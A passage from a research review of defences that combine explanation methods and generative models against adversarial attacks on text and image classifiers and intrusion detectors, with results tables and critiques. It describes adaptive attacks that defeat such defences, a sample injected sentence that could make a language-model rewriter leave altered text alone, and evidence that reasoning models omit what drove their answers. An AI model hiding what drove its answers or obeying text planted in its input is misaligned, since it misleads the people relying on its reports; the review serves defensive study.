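where W holds a head's attention weights and ∇W is the gradient of the predicted label's score with respect to them. A word scores high if the model attends to it and that attention supports the label. A second map uses the gradients alone. (Sabir and colleagues call it "integrated gradients", but it is not the usual method of that name.)

The detector uses summary statistics, such as the mean, spread and skew of the scores in each map. It also uses statistics on how common the words are in the training data and how many scores are outliers. A model built from decision trees learned to separate 1,000 clean texts from 1,000 attacked ones.

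Ordinary word swaps do change these maps. The spread of scores in the attention map was almost the same for clean training and clean test texts, but attacked texts differed from clean test texts by 1.3 to 2.3 standard deviations. Sabir and colleagues also tried an autoencoder trained only on clean texts. Adding attacked examples generally improved detection, but going beyond about four types of attack helped little.

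To choose the words to replace, a second model combines six signals for each word:

- the attribution scores of the word and its neighbours
- the drop in the classifier's confidence when the word is hidden
- whether hiding it changes the label
- how rare it is in clean training text
- whether it breaks the grammar
- its weight in a simple word-counting classifier

Replacements come from three sources, with up to ten candidates from each. WordNet, a dictionary database, supplies synonyms. GloVe, a table that represents words as lists of numbers, supplies words with similar lists. BERT supplies words that fit the gap when the suspect word is hidden. Alert-ME adds up four numbers for each candidate: the drop in confidence in the current label, the similarity of the new sentence to the old one, the similarity of the two words, and the candidate's frequency in the training data. It keeps the candidate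 with the highest total if it lowers the confidence or changes the label, then moves on to the next suspect word.

Alert-ME is a hybrid defence in a limited sense, because only its BERT step is generative. That step is a textual counterpart of inpainting, whereas WordNet and GloVe are lookup tables. The published results don't separate BERT's contribution from that of the other two.

Alert-ME refers a text to a human analyst when it finds no suitable replacement, when the detector still flags the rewritten text, or when the label has not changed. The analyst also sees the suspect words, the candidate replacements and the changes in confidence.

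### What Alert-ME detects and recovers

Sabir and colleagues tested the defence against seven attacks on BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind. They trained on three of the attacks and used the other four only for testing. The table gives detection results for BERT first and RoBERTa second. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean texts that pass, so guessing scores 50%. The last column gives the median share of detected attacks that received the correct label after rewriting.

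| Dataset | Labels | Balanced accuracy | Clean texts flagged | Correct after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 88.3%, 85.8% | 14.0%, 16.5% | 80.5% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 90.8%, 87.5% | 13.0%, 17.5% | 96.2% |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 2 | 89.0%, 88.5% | 13.5%, 13.5% | – |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 93.3%, 94.6% | 8.0%, 8.0% | 96.7% |

Alert-ME's balanced accuracy averages 89.7%. An older detector, WDR, which records how the classifier's output changes when each word is removed, averages 87.0% in the same tests. Alert-ME's larger advantage is speed, since it extracts its features in under a tenth of a second per text, compared with about 6 seconds for WDR and 18 for a detector based on SHAP. Rewriting is slower, and the whole process takes 6.94 seconds on average. Sabir and colleagues recommend using only the detector when decisions must be immediate.

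The detector generalised well to some unfamiliar attacks, with a median accuracy of 95.5% on TextFooler, a synonym-swapping attack that was not in its training data. It did worst on BAE (83.5%), even though it had trained on that attack. BAE uses BERT to suggest replacements that fit the context, so its substitutions look more natural.

Finding the altered words was much harder than detecting that a text had been altered. The next table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over the four datasets and two classifiers, for each signal alone and for Alert-ME's combination of them.

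| Signal used to locate altered words | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Drop in confidence when the word is hidden | 62.1% |
| Attribution score | 65.0% |
| Rarity of the word | 66.1% |
| Alert-ME's combination | 71.2% |

Premise 3 is therefore weak for word swaps. An attribution score locates altered words no better than word frequency does, probably because unaltered texts also have influential words. Even the combination missed 32% to 47% of the altered words and flagged 13% to 26% of the unaltered ones. At the rates for BERT on IMDB, it would flag about six of ten altered words in a 161-word review, along with about 40 unaltered words.

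Backdoor triggers are probably easier to locate than synonym swaps. *Unmasking Backdoors* reports that a trigger word dominates the attention and gradient scores of a backdoored language model. A trigger word therefore resembles a visible patch on an image, while a synonym swap is closer to a faint perturbation.

Alert-ME recovers 96% of labels despite missing many altered words, partly because most of the datasets have only two labels. On those datasets, a defence could correct every detected attack by switching the label, for example from "negative" to "positive", without rewriting any text. AG News is a more informative test because it has four possible topics, and there the recovery rate is 80.5%.

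A rewritten text can also get the correct label without recovering its original meaning. In one sample report, an attacked film review contained the phrase "poltergeists in the closet", where "poltergeists" had probably replaced "ghosts". Alert-ME changed the phrase to "commonplaces in the closet" and replaced "dimwit" with "plainspoken". The classifier then changed its label with 99.6% confidence, and Alert-ME recorded a successful conversion. Sabir and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rate rewritten texts from 1 to 5. Meaning and grammar mostly scored 3 to 4, and fluency scored slightly lower.

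Across all tests, Alert-ME gave the right final label for about 84% of texts. The figure rises to 89% if wrong labels that came with an alert are counted as successes. But alerts were rare in a separate test of BERT on 500 clean texts and 500 TextFooler attacks per dataset. On attacked AG News texts, 10% of the results were wrong but only 0.8% of the texts triggered an alert, so an analyst would have been alerted to fewer than one error in ten.

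Sabir and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence and accepted only word swaps that kept the two maps similar to those of the original text. The share of attacks that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection was often below 14%, and sometimes zero. Without the restriction, the share reached 36% in one case. According to their description, however, the detection score in this test compares each text with its original, which a deployed defence wouldn't have. The attackers also didn't try to find swaps that would still fool the classifier after the rewriting.

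### Repair by a reasoning model

A large language model can find, repair and explain an alteration in one pass. Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *ExplainableGuard*, do this with DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Their prompt instructs it to check a text for four kinds of anomaly:

- characters, such as typos, invisible characters and look-alike letters
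- words, such as odd synonyms and suspicious insertions
- structure, such as commands embedded in the text
- meaning, such as a statement that contradicts its context

The model then classifies the text as adversarial or not and returns a cleaned version, a short explanation and its full reasoning. It doesn't use the gradients or attention weights of the classifier it protects, so it can defend a classifier available only through an online service.

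Guan and colleagues protected GPT-3.5-turbo against PromptAttack, which instructs a language model to alter a text so that the model's answer changes. The stronger version includes worked examples in its instructions. The task in SST-2 and IMDB is to identify the sentiment of a review. In RTE it is to decide whether one statement follows from another, and in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing. The table shows attack success rates without and with the defence.

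| Attack | SST-2 | RTE | QQP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptAttack | 56.0% → 40.9% | 34.3% → 13.2% | 21.5% → 18.6% | 38.7% → 30.1% |
| PromptAttack with examples | 75.2% → 48.6% | 36.1% → 10.3% | 17.3% → 14.0% | – |

The defence removed most of the successful attacks on RTE, but far fewer on the other datasets. Nearly half of the stronger attacks on SST-2 still succeeded, partly because a sentiment attack may add or reverse an opinion, so the defender has to guess what the writer thought. In one repaired example, the attack had added "unfortunately" to the end of a favourable sentence, and the model deleted the word because it clashed with the rest.

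Two annotators rated, from 1 to 5, the explanations for 40 successful repairs. They also rated explanations from a version with the same prompt but without step-by-step reasoning.

| Rating | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.09 | 2.99 |
| Specificity | 3.92 | 3.02 |
| Usefulness against similar attacks | 3.50 | 2.89 |
| Conciseness | 3.23 | 3.62 |
| Would trust the defence in use | 72.5% | 42.5% |

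All the differences are statistically significant. The trust measure was lenient, because an item counted as trusted if either annotator said yes. All 40 items were successful repairs, so the ratings can't show whether a reader would notice a wrong one. Guan and colleagues used the version without reasoning only to compare explanations, so it is unclear whether the reasoning improved the repairs.

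### Rewriting without an explanation

Other text defences omit the explanation. *Large Language Model Sentinel* describes an earlier defence that also uses a language-model agent to clean the text. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that its reported protection is stronger than ExplainableGuard's on some tests, including SST-2, and present explainability as their main contribution.

*GenFighter* (Islam, Serra and Jajodia, 2024) rewrites the whole text without looking for altered words. It assumes that a successful attack produces text unlike the classifier's training data. The method generates several paraphrases, scores how closely the classifier's internal representation of each one resembles those of the training data, and keeps the most typical. If these still look unusual, it paraphrases them again. It then averages the classifier's outputs for the best versions, giving more weight to the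 most typical ones.

In the main tests, the attacks queried the complete defended system and adjusted each word swap based on its responses. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy. "Paraphrasing only" leaves out the search for typical versions.

| Dataset and defence | Clean | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, undefended | 94.6% | 54.9% | 49.6% | 58.3% |
| AG News, paraphrasing only | 94.6% | 67.1% | 59.7% | 61.8% |
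| AG News, GenFighter | 94.3% | 78.3% | 79.7% | 65.8% |
| SST-2, undefended | 94.1% | 35.2% | 33.6% | 25.9% |
| SST-2, paraphrasing only | 94.7% | 38.5% | 35.8% | 27.2% |
| SST-2, GenFighter | 93.1% | 51.2% | 60.9% | 27.6% |

GenFighter recovers much of the lost accuracy against PWWS and TextFooler, which pick synonyms from a dictionary or a table of similar words. On SST-2, it gains only 1.7 points against BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose substitutions. BAE, the attack that Alert-ME's detector handled worst, also uses a language model. Both results suggest that defences of this kind depend partly on attackers choosing slightly unnatural words.

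Islam and colleagues also tested GenFighter against attacks prepared in advance using the undefended classifier. Its accuracy on SST-2 under BERT-Attack was 50.4%, compared with 27.6% in the main tests, and its accuracy on AG News was 6 to 10 points higher than in the main tests. Most of Alert-ME's results come from attacks prepared in advance, so they probably overstate how well Alert-ME would do against an attacker who could query it.

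On prepared TextFooler attacks on AG News, Alert-ME, which finds the altered words, reached 90.0% accuracy with BERT, and GenFighter, which rewrites the whole text, reached 87.4% with RoBERTa. The classifiers and samples differ, so this small gap isn't evidence that finding the altered words works better. Finding them does, however, give an analyst specific words to inspect and preserve more of the writer's wording.

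### Attribution scores and written reasoning

Alert-ME computes its attribution scores from the classifier under attack, so a high score for "first-class" reflects how that classifier arrived at "negative". A defender can check the score by hiding the word and running the classifier again. The score doesn't give a reason in words, as a written explanation would. An attacker may also be able to manipulate it, as Zhang and colleagues did with attribution maps for images.

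DeepSeek-Reasoner has no access to the inner workings of GPT-3.5-turbo, so it can point out what looks odd in the text but can't show which oddity changed GPT-3.5-turbo's answer. It may correct a harmless misspelling and describe the edit that mattered as tidying up.

The model's reasoning may not describe what drove the repair. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions and found that DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same family, mentioned the hint in only 39% of the cases where it had used one. The experiment didn't involve repairing text, but it shows that plausible reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer. Guan and colleagues did not test whether their model's reasoning was faithful in this sense, for example by editing the reasoning and checking whether the repair changed with it.

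Some of the published examples pair correct repairs with doubtful explanations. In one, an attack on QQP had changed "goal" to "gaol", and the model restored the right word. Its explanation called "gaol" a homophone of "goal", although "gaol" is an old spelling of "jail" and is pronounced like it. The explanation also suggested that the misspelling was meant to get past keyword filters, but the attack was meant to change the answer to a question about whether two sentences matched. Another explanation attributed the misspelling "gurl" to an attempt to evade child-safety filters. A reader could easily accept these explanations because the repairs are right.

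### When the text misleads the rewriter

A rewriting model has to work from text the attacker altered. When Alert-ME uses BERT to fill one gap, any altered words that Alert-ME missed remain in the context and may lead BERT to predict words that fit the attack. Jujutsu had the same problem with images when it repainted only some of a patch's pixels and its GAN filled them in using the rest. A paraphraser can also preserve an attack by accurately rewording the altered text.

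Large language models are also vulnerable because they follow instructions. An attacker could add a sentence claiming that an editor has already checked the text and that it should not be changed. ExplainableGuard's prompt tells the model to look for embedded commands, but the model could also obey them. Guan and colleagues tested the defence only against PromptAttack and acknowledge that an attack tailored to the reasoning model could get around it.

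Checking the result with a separate detector, as Alert-ME does, may catch some failures. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) proposes a check that requires no knowledge of the attack. It masks important words and measures how far the classifier's internal representation shifts, based on the hypothesis that attacked texts are less stable than unaltered ones.

### What happens to honest text

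Alert-ME is most likely to damage a clean text when its detector flags the text by mistake. A rewrite counts as successful only if it changes the label, so if the original label was right, the search pushes the classifier towards a wrong one. In tests without an attack, a median of 69.2% of the wrongly flagged texts had the correct label afterwards. Most clean texts don't go through this step, and overall accuracy on the 500 clean texts in each dataset was 91.2% for IMDB and 96.0% for AG News. But Alert-ME also runs a spelling corrector on texts it doesn't flag, which could alter slang or unusual names.

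GenFighter lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 points across three datasets and two classifiers. Islam and colleagues warn that the risk is greater in specialised writing, where an apparent synonym can change the meaning of a scientific claim.

Guan and colleagues report no results for unattacked text, but their examples suggest where errors could arise. One attacked film review praised a sad and touching story, complained about the ending, and concluded "except for that, I hate the movie". The model correctly changed "hate" to "love". In an unaltered review, a word or sentence may also clash with the rest because the reviewer was sarcastic, careless or had mixed feelings, and the same reasoning would then reverse a real opinion. A service using such a defence could limit the harm by giving the rewritten text only to the classifier and still showing people the original.

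## Systems whose explanations inform people but do not act on the input

Some systems contain both a generative model and an explanation method, but the explanation only goes to a developer or an analyst and does not affect how the system handles an attack. One can identify these systems by removing the explainer, repeating the attack, and checking that robust accuracy and the detection rate stay the same.

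ExplainableGuard produces a written explanation alongside the repaired text, but no part of the system uses the explanation. By contrast, Februus needs Grad-CAM to produce the mask it uses for repairs, and a detector that reconstructs SHAP values takes those values as its input.

The test has to cover design and training as well as use. Roshan and Zafar's intrusion detector computes no explanations when it runs, but without SHAP they would have chosen different features for it. The test shows only whether an explainer makes a difference, so checking whether a mask is in the right place, for example, takes a separate control experiment.

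### A classifier that works by Bayes' rule

Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, use a generative model as part of the classifier itself. An ordinary classifier learns the boundaries between classes. A generative classifier learns what the images of each class look like, and uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from an image to its class:

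p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

Here p(x | y) is the probability of the image x if its class is y, and p(y) is how common the class is. The denominator p(x) is the same for every class, so if all classes are equally common, as in CIFAR-10, the classifier picks the class that makes the image most probable.

These probabilities are tiny, so the classifier works with their logarithms. Suppose there are only three classes, and an image has log-probabilities of −1,000 as a cat, −1,002 as a dog and −1,010 as a truck. Only the differences between these values affect the result, which is 88% for cat, 12% for dog and almost nothing for truck. To change the label, an attacker has to make the image more probable as a dog than as a cat. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is harder than pushing an image across a boundary.

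Their classifier takes in both the image, x₁, and the features that a pre-trained network called VGG-16 extracts from it, x₂. It assumes that three things produced them: the class y, a possible perturbation m, and all other factors, z. Nobody observes m or z, so the classifier has to consider many possible values:

log p(x₁, x₂, y) = log ∫ p(x₁, x₂ | y, z, m) · p(m) · p(z) · p(y) dm dz

No one can compute this integral exactly, so a variational autoencoder approximates it by proposing likely values of m and z for a given class and scoring how well they account for the image and its features. The classifier repeats this for every class (ten in CIFAR-10, a hundred in CIFAR-100) and compares the estimates.

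The model was trained only on clean images, with m set to zero. The published training objective has no term for the network that estimates m, although the classifier relies on those estimates when classifying images. It is therefore unclear how the model learned to recognise a perturbation.

### Results under attack

Zhao and colleagues tested versions that take features from an earlier or a later layer of VGG-16. The "shallow" version had 92.48% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.11% on CIFAR-100. The "deep" version scored less than a point higher on each, but was less robust.

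The attacker knew the model, but FGSM lowered accuracy by less than 10 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even at the largest budget of 0.2. A 30-step PGD attack did more damage, leaving robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 80% at a budget of 0.05 but at about 50% at 0.1. On CIFAR-100 the model resisted PGD less well, though still better than the five other classifiers in the comparison. Two of these were ordinary networks, whose accuracy fell below 20% on both datasets before the budget reached 0.05.

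The size of these budgets is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues describe the PGD budget of 0.05 as a p = 2 norm, which would make it only a tenth of the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5. If they instead limited the largest change to any pixel value, 0.05 would be about 13/255, well above the usual 8/255. The second reading fits the collapse of the ordinary networks better.

The classifier also draws m and z at random for each prediction, but Zhao and colleagues don't mention averaging gradients over these draws. They didn't use AutoAttack either, so stronger tests might lower the figures, as they did for diffusion purifiers.

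### What its interpretability scores measure

Zhao and colleagues attribute the robustness to better interpretability, which they measured in two ways. The first used counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that receive a different label. They treated adversarial examples as counterfactuals and recorded how large a perturbation and how many steps the attack needed. They took larger perturbations and more steps as signs of an interpretable model.

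These measurements describe robustness. On CIFAR-10, a repeated version of FGSM reduced the plain VGG-16 network to 40% accuracy in one step and GBZ-CONV9, an earlier generative classifier, to the same level in five. It did not reduce Zhao and colleagues' model to that level within 30 steps. These results are useful evidence about the attack, but they can't show that interpretability causes robustness, because both terms refer to the same property.

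The second analysis, of feature interactions, uses ROAR (remove and retrain). The researchers rank the pixels by importance using integrated gradients, replace the top 30% with an average colour, and retrain the model on the altered images. A large loss of accuracy suggests that the top-ranked pixels were important to the model.

| Model | Type | ROAR score |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Ordinary | 0.48 |
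| DBX-FC1 | Ordinary | 0.50 |
| Deep CAMA | Generative | 0.25 |
| GBZ-CONV9 | Generative | 0.43 |
| GBY-CONV9 | Generative | 0.56 |
| Zhao and colleagues, deep | Combined | 0.54 |
| Zhao and colleagues, shallow | Combined | 0.74 |

The shallow model has the highest score and is also the most robust, but among the other models a higher score does not consistently go with greater robustness. Two of the three earlier generative classifiers score below both ordinary networks, which were the easiest to attack. Zhao and colleagues call one of these two, GBZ-CONV9, the most robust of the generative baselines. The comparison also lacks a version that replaces random pixels, so a high score could come from a model that performs badly when any pixels are missing.

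Zhao and colleagues applied integrated gradients to classifiers that were already trained, so removing the explanations would not change any of the accuracy figures. They revised their preprint in December 2025 and retitled it *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, but the abstract still reports only a correlation between interpretability and robustness.

### X-THREAT

In *X-THREAT framework*, Qaisarani, Badri and colleagues (2026) present X-THREAT, an intrusion detection system designed to catch rare kinds of intrusion. One of its datasets, CICIDS2017, has 2.83 million traffic records but only 11 examples of Heartbleed, an attack that exploits a flaw in encryption software. A detector can hardly learn to recognise an attack from so few examples.

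A VAE-GAN creates additional records of rare attacks. Its variational autoencoder compresses real records into short codes, and its GAN turns similar codes into realistic new records. The system gives each new record the label of the nearest group of real ones and discards records that look implausible. This added 100 synthetic Heartbleed records to the 11 real ones, and 180 synthetic Infiltration records to the 36 real ones. The F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.52 to 0.82 for Heartbleed and from 0.48 to 0.77 for Infiltration.

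The Heartbleed result is hard to accept as reported. Splitting 11 records over five rounds of testing leaves two or three per round, so the share caught in each round could only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. But the reported average is 0.84, with a standard deviation between rounds of only 0.012.

X-THREAT uses SHAP to explain alerts. It multiplies each SHAP value by a weight for the context, such as the time of day, and puts the top features into a template sentence. In one example, a weight of 1.4 raised the destination port's value from 0.30 to 0.42, and a weight of 0.9 lowered the value for the interval between packets from 0.40 to 0.36, so the port moved to the top of the explanation. The weighted values no longer sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline, as SHAP values should.

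When Qaisarani and colleagues replaced the weighted SHAP values with ordinary ones, the share of rare attacks caught stayed at 0.96 and the overall F1 score at 0.955. Only their measure of explanation quality changed, falling from 0.87 to 0.81. They did not test removing SHAP altogether, but that should not affect detection either, because the system computes explanations only on request, after the detector has decided.

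X-THREAT was not tested against adversarial evasion. The paper uses "adversarial" mainly for the contest inside the GAN, and lists adversarial robustness tests as future work. It also describes a planned test on "zero-day" attacks, for which whole classes of intrusion were withheld from training. That test covers unfamiliar intrusions, not ones that an attacker has adjusted until the detector labels them normal. No table gives a separate result for the withheld classes, and two of them, Heartbleed and Infiltration, are the classes that were augmented.

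The VAE-GAN runs only during training, so the deployed system does not clean or screen suspicious records. Training on more varied intrusions might make evasion harder, but that remains untested.

### Why an analyst may need reasons anyway

An explanation can be useful even if it does not change how the system labels an input. An alert that contains only "intrusion, 95%" gives an analyst little to investigate. If the alert also includes the reason, such as heavy outbound traffic on port 8080 at night, the analyst can check whether someone scheduled a backup, then close the alert or isolate the machine.

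*Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment for Intelligent Governance* (2026) treats accuracy and trustworthiness as related but distinct requirements, because the people responsible for critical infrastructure must be able to examine and challenge a decision. Explanations also help developers. If they reveal that a detector relies on a chance pattern in its training data, developers can correct the detector before an attacker finds the weakness.

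Explanations can also save time. The analyst in the earlier example needed 21 shifts to check a detector's alarms. Explanations that halved the time per alarm would save more than ten of those shifts with no change in the detector, provided the analyst didn't also dismiss real attacks more quickly.

How much explanations help analysts depends on how they are presented. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, warns that unexplained alerts lead people to trust a system either too much or too little. It reports that explanations help most when they are built into the tools analysts already use, and that many fail because they don't correspond to concepts from security work.

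### Whether explanations help people catch attacks

If a person can overrule the classifier, the removal test should include the person and compare people who see an explanation with people who don't. When perturbations are faint, people have little besides the explanation to go on. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020) describes surveys in which people identified ordinary attacked images at rates close to chance.

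In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) asked 160 people to predict which of two labels a classifier would give a photograph. Some of the photographs were "natural adversarial images", which are unaltered but which the classifier mislabels with high confidence. The table shows the share of correct predictions for a typical participant, calculated from the published regression coefficients.

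| Explanation shown | Classifier wrong | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 97% |
| Attribution maps | 49% | 95% |
| Example images | 35% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 88% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the classifier would label an image as they would. Attribution maps nearly doubled their success at predicting its answers on the misleading photographs, probably by showing that it was relying on something odd. But the resulting 49% is no better than chance with two labels, and every kind of explanation made people slightly worse at predicting the classifier's answers when it was correct.

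In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 members of the public photographs, each with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heat map or three training images with the same label. A third of the photographs were real PGD attacks with a budget of 16/255, and nobody told the participants which.

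On attacked ImageNet photographs, heat maps helped slightly or not at all. The three training images helped most, and people who saw them judged 75.07% of the attacked photographs correctly, about four percentage points more than people who saw only the confidence score. When the classifier gave the wrong breed for attacked photographs of dogs, every type of explanation made people more likely to accept the wrong label. A heat map that highlights a dog's body looks reasonable whichever breed the classifier names.

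The same happened with unaltered photographs. The table shows the share of labels people judged correctly when the classifier was right and when it was wrong.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet, right | ImageNet, wrong | Dogs, right | Dogs, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
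| Heat map of the main object | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Three training images | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

Extremal perturbation searches for the pixels that best support the label. On images of dogs, it helped people accept four more correct labels in every hundred, but they caught nine fewer errors. A separate program produced the heat map of the main object without any information about the classifier's decision. Over all the ImageNet images, attacked and unaltered, people did about as well with this heat map (72.1%) as with Grad-CAM (72.6%), so Grad-CAM's information about the classifier apparently added very little.

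Eleven researchers in machine learning and computer vision took the same test. Those shown Grad-CAM explanations judged 32 of 46 attacked images correctly, and those shown training images judged 47 of 64 correctly. The groups are too small to establish a difference, but expertise didn't make the attacks obvious. Participants in both parts of the study only accepted or rejected a label, so the study tested their ability to spot errors but not to correct them.

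### Unearned trust

Explanations can make a wrong answer more believable. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) asked people whether a classifier's label was relevant to an attacked photograph. Participants judged 22.01% of the labels relevant when they saw the whole photograph, and 30.80% when they saw only the parts that LIME had marked as important. Stock and Cisse regard this as a benefit because LIME sometimes highlighted a real object that people had overlooked. In other cases, hiding the surroundings made a wrong label plausible, which would help an attacker.

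Examples can have a similar effect. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with handwritten digits, in which people who saw similar training images judged the classifier's errors "less incorrect".

Written explanations may be even riskier. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave more than 200 people answers with explanations from a language model. Some answers were wrong and had explanations written to persuade, but people trusted them almost as much as correct answers with ordinary explanations. The most effective persuasive explanations imitated an expert, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics, and people were most vulnerable on hard tasks. An attacker who controls the explanation may therefore not need to change the classifier's input.

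A rise in trust is poor evidence that a defence works. In the 2024 master's thesis *Analysing Model Attacks in Machine Learning Pipeline*, Elemosho found that short explanations increased people's satisfaction and trust, and that longer ones added little. Qaisarani and colleagues report that analysts' trust was 84% with X-THREAT's explanations and 67% with ordinary SHAP. Neither result shows that people caught more attacks.

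Qaisarani and colleagues also propose a score that multiplies analysts' accuracy by their confidence and divides the result by the time they take. If confidence rose from 0.6 to 0.9 while accuracy stayed at 70% and the time taken did not change, the score would rise by half.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes a more useful measurement, which counts how often people change their judgement of an alert after reading the explanation. If the alerts included attacked inputs, researchers could compare how many changes corrected a mistake with how many introduced one.

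## Testing the two parts together

The fourth premise is that an attacker cannot easily defeat both parts of a hybrid defence at once. This is attractive because two checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their failures were independent.

In practice the failures may overlap. If the first check misses 10% of attacks and the second misses 90% of those, 9% get past both, so the second check adds almost nothing. The attacker also chooses the input. Even if only 1% of perturbations pass both checks, an attacker who tries 300 independent ones on the same image has a 95% chance of at least one success. A gradient attack does better than random guessing because each step moves towards inputs that pass.

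Overlap is especially likely when the explanation comes from the attacked classifier. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes "feature adversaries", which proved effective against many detectors. The attacker perturbs an image until the activations in some inner layer match those of a real image from another class. If the late-layer activations of a dog photograph match those of a cat photograph, the classifier labels the dog "cat", and Grad-CAM, which uses the same activations, produces the map it would produce for the cat photograph. A separately trained generative model is more plausibly independent, but a perturbation aimed at a classifier can disturb it too, as Dou and colleagues found with their masked autoencoder.

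### Earlier attempts to combine defences

Before most hybrid defences existed, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested the independence argument in *Adversarial Example Defenses* by attacking three other combinations. The first, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's output on an image with its outputs on a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colours. The second combines one general classifier with specialists for easily confused classes. He and colleagues built the third by joining three unrelated detectors, and it raises an alarm if any of them flags the image.

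They sampled 100 test images per dataset, kept those the classifier labelled correctly, and found an undetected adversarial example for every one of these images. The table gives the average perturbation size, measured as straight-line distance.

| Combination | Dataset | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
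| General classifier and specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

Combining defences forced the attacker to make larger changes, but on CIFAR-10 the changes were still imperceptible. Beating the combined squeezing defence on CIFAR-10 took a smaller perturbation than beating colour reduction alone. This looks odd, because an input that passes the combined check should usually survive colour reduction too. The search against colour reduction alone probably missed smaller perturbations.

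To attack the three detectors together, He and colleagues turned them into one more class. If F(x)_i is the classifier's score for class i and D(x) is the highest of the three alarm scores, positive when any detector objects, the extra class scores

(D(x) + 1) · max_j F(x)_j

This score is the highest exactly when there is an alarm. An ordinary attack that aims for one of the original classes therefore also has to avoid all three detectors.

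He and colleagues also tested directly how often attacks built to evade one detector evaded another. Attacks built to evade a detector trained on images also evaded a second detector, based on the network's last hidden layer, 96% of the time, so the second detector would have caught few of them. Attacks built to evade the second detector evaded the first only 21% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, even though nearly all had already been tested against adaptive attacks. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences replied and confirmed the results.

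One of the thirteen defences relied on two checks that seemed to conflict. An input had to keep its label under random noise, which suggests that it lies far from the boundary between classes. It also had to be easy to turn into an adversarial example, which suggests that it lies close. The original test used a sum of four loss terms to try to satisfy all the requirements at once. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example and moved it back towards the clean image, using binary search to find a point that passed both checks. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no attacks detected.

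ME-Net, another of the thirteen defences, resembles a hybrid defence with a random mask, since it deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its standard version had 35% robust accuracy under BPDA. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged each gradient over 40 random masks, accuracy fell to 15%. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves by itself.

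In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in nine defences that adjust the input or the model during classification. Four of them made an already robust classifier less robust. One of these four had a claimed robust accuracy of 63.83%, but its measured accuracy was 58.4%. The classifier alone reached 59.4%, and adding the defence made it take 407 times as long to run.

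The newest evidence includes a test by Wang and colleagues of a hybrid defence, Divide and Conquer, the attention-guided method of Pei and colleagues. They used attacks they had prepared on a simple diffusion purifier. These succeeded on 69.6% of images, slightly more often than against DiffPure. The mask gave no visible protection, even though the attacker had ignored the explanation.

### What a joint test has to include

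A sound test gives the attacker full knowledge of both parts and optimises against them in one search. The attack by Zhang and colleagues on classifiers and attribution maps provides a template. Within the perturbation budget, it minimises

ℓ_label( f(x), c_t ) + λ · ℓ_map( g(x), m_t )

where f is the classifier, g the explanation method, c_t the label the attacker wants, m_t the map the attacker wants, and λ the weight on the second goal. For a defence that repairs its input, f(x) becomes f(R(x, M(x))), where M(x) is the mask and R the repaired image. For a detector that reconstructs explanations, the second term becomes the reconstruction error, which has to stay below the alarm threshold.

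The search needs a gradient through the mask. A change to the input affects the repaired image directly and also by moving the mask:

dR/dx = ∂R/∂x + (∂R/∂M) · (∂M/∂x)

With a hard threshold τ on each pixel's score A, the last factor is zero almost everywhere. When computing gradients, the tester can replace the threshold with a smooth step, 1/(1 + e^(−(A − τ)/T)). With τ at 0.8 and T at 0.02, raising a pixel's score from 0.78 to 0.79 raises its mask value from 0.27 to 0.38, so the attack has a nonzero gradient to use. The final measurement must still use the hard threshold.

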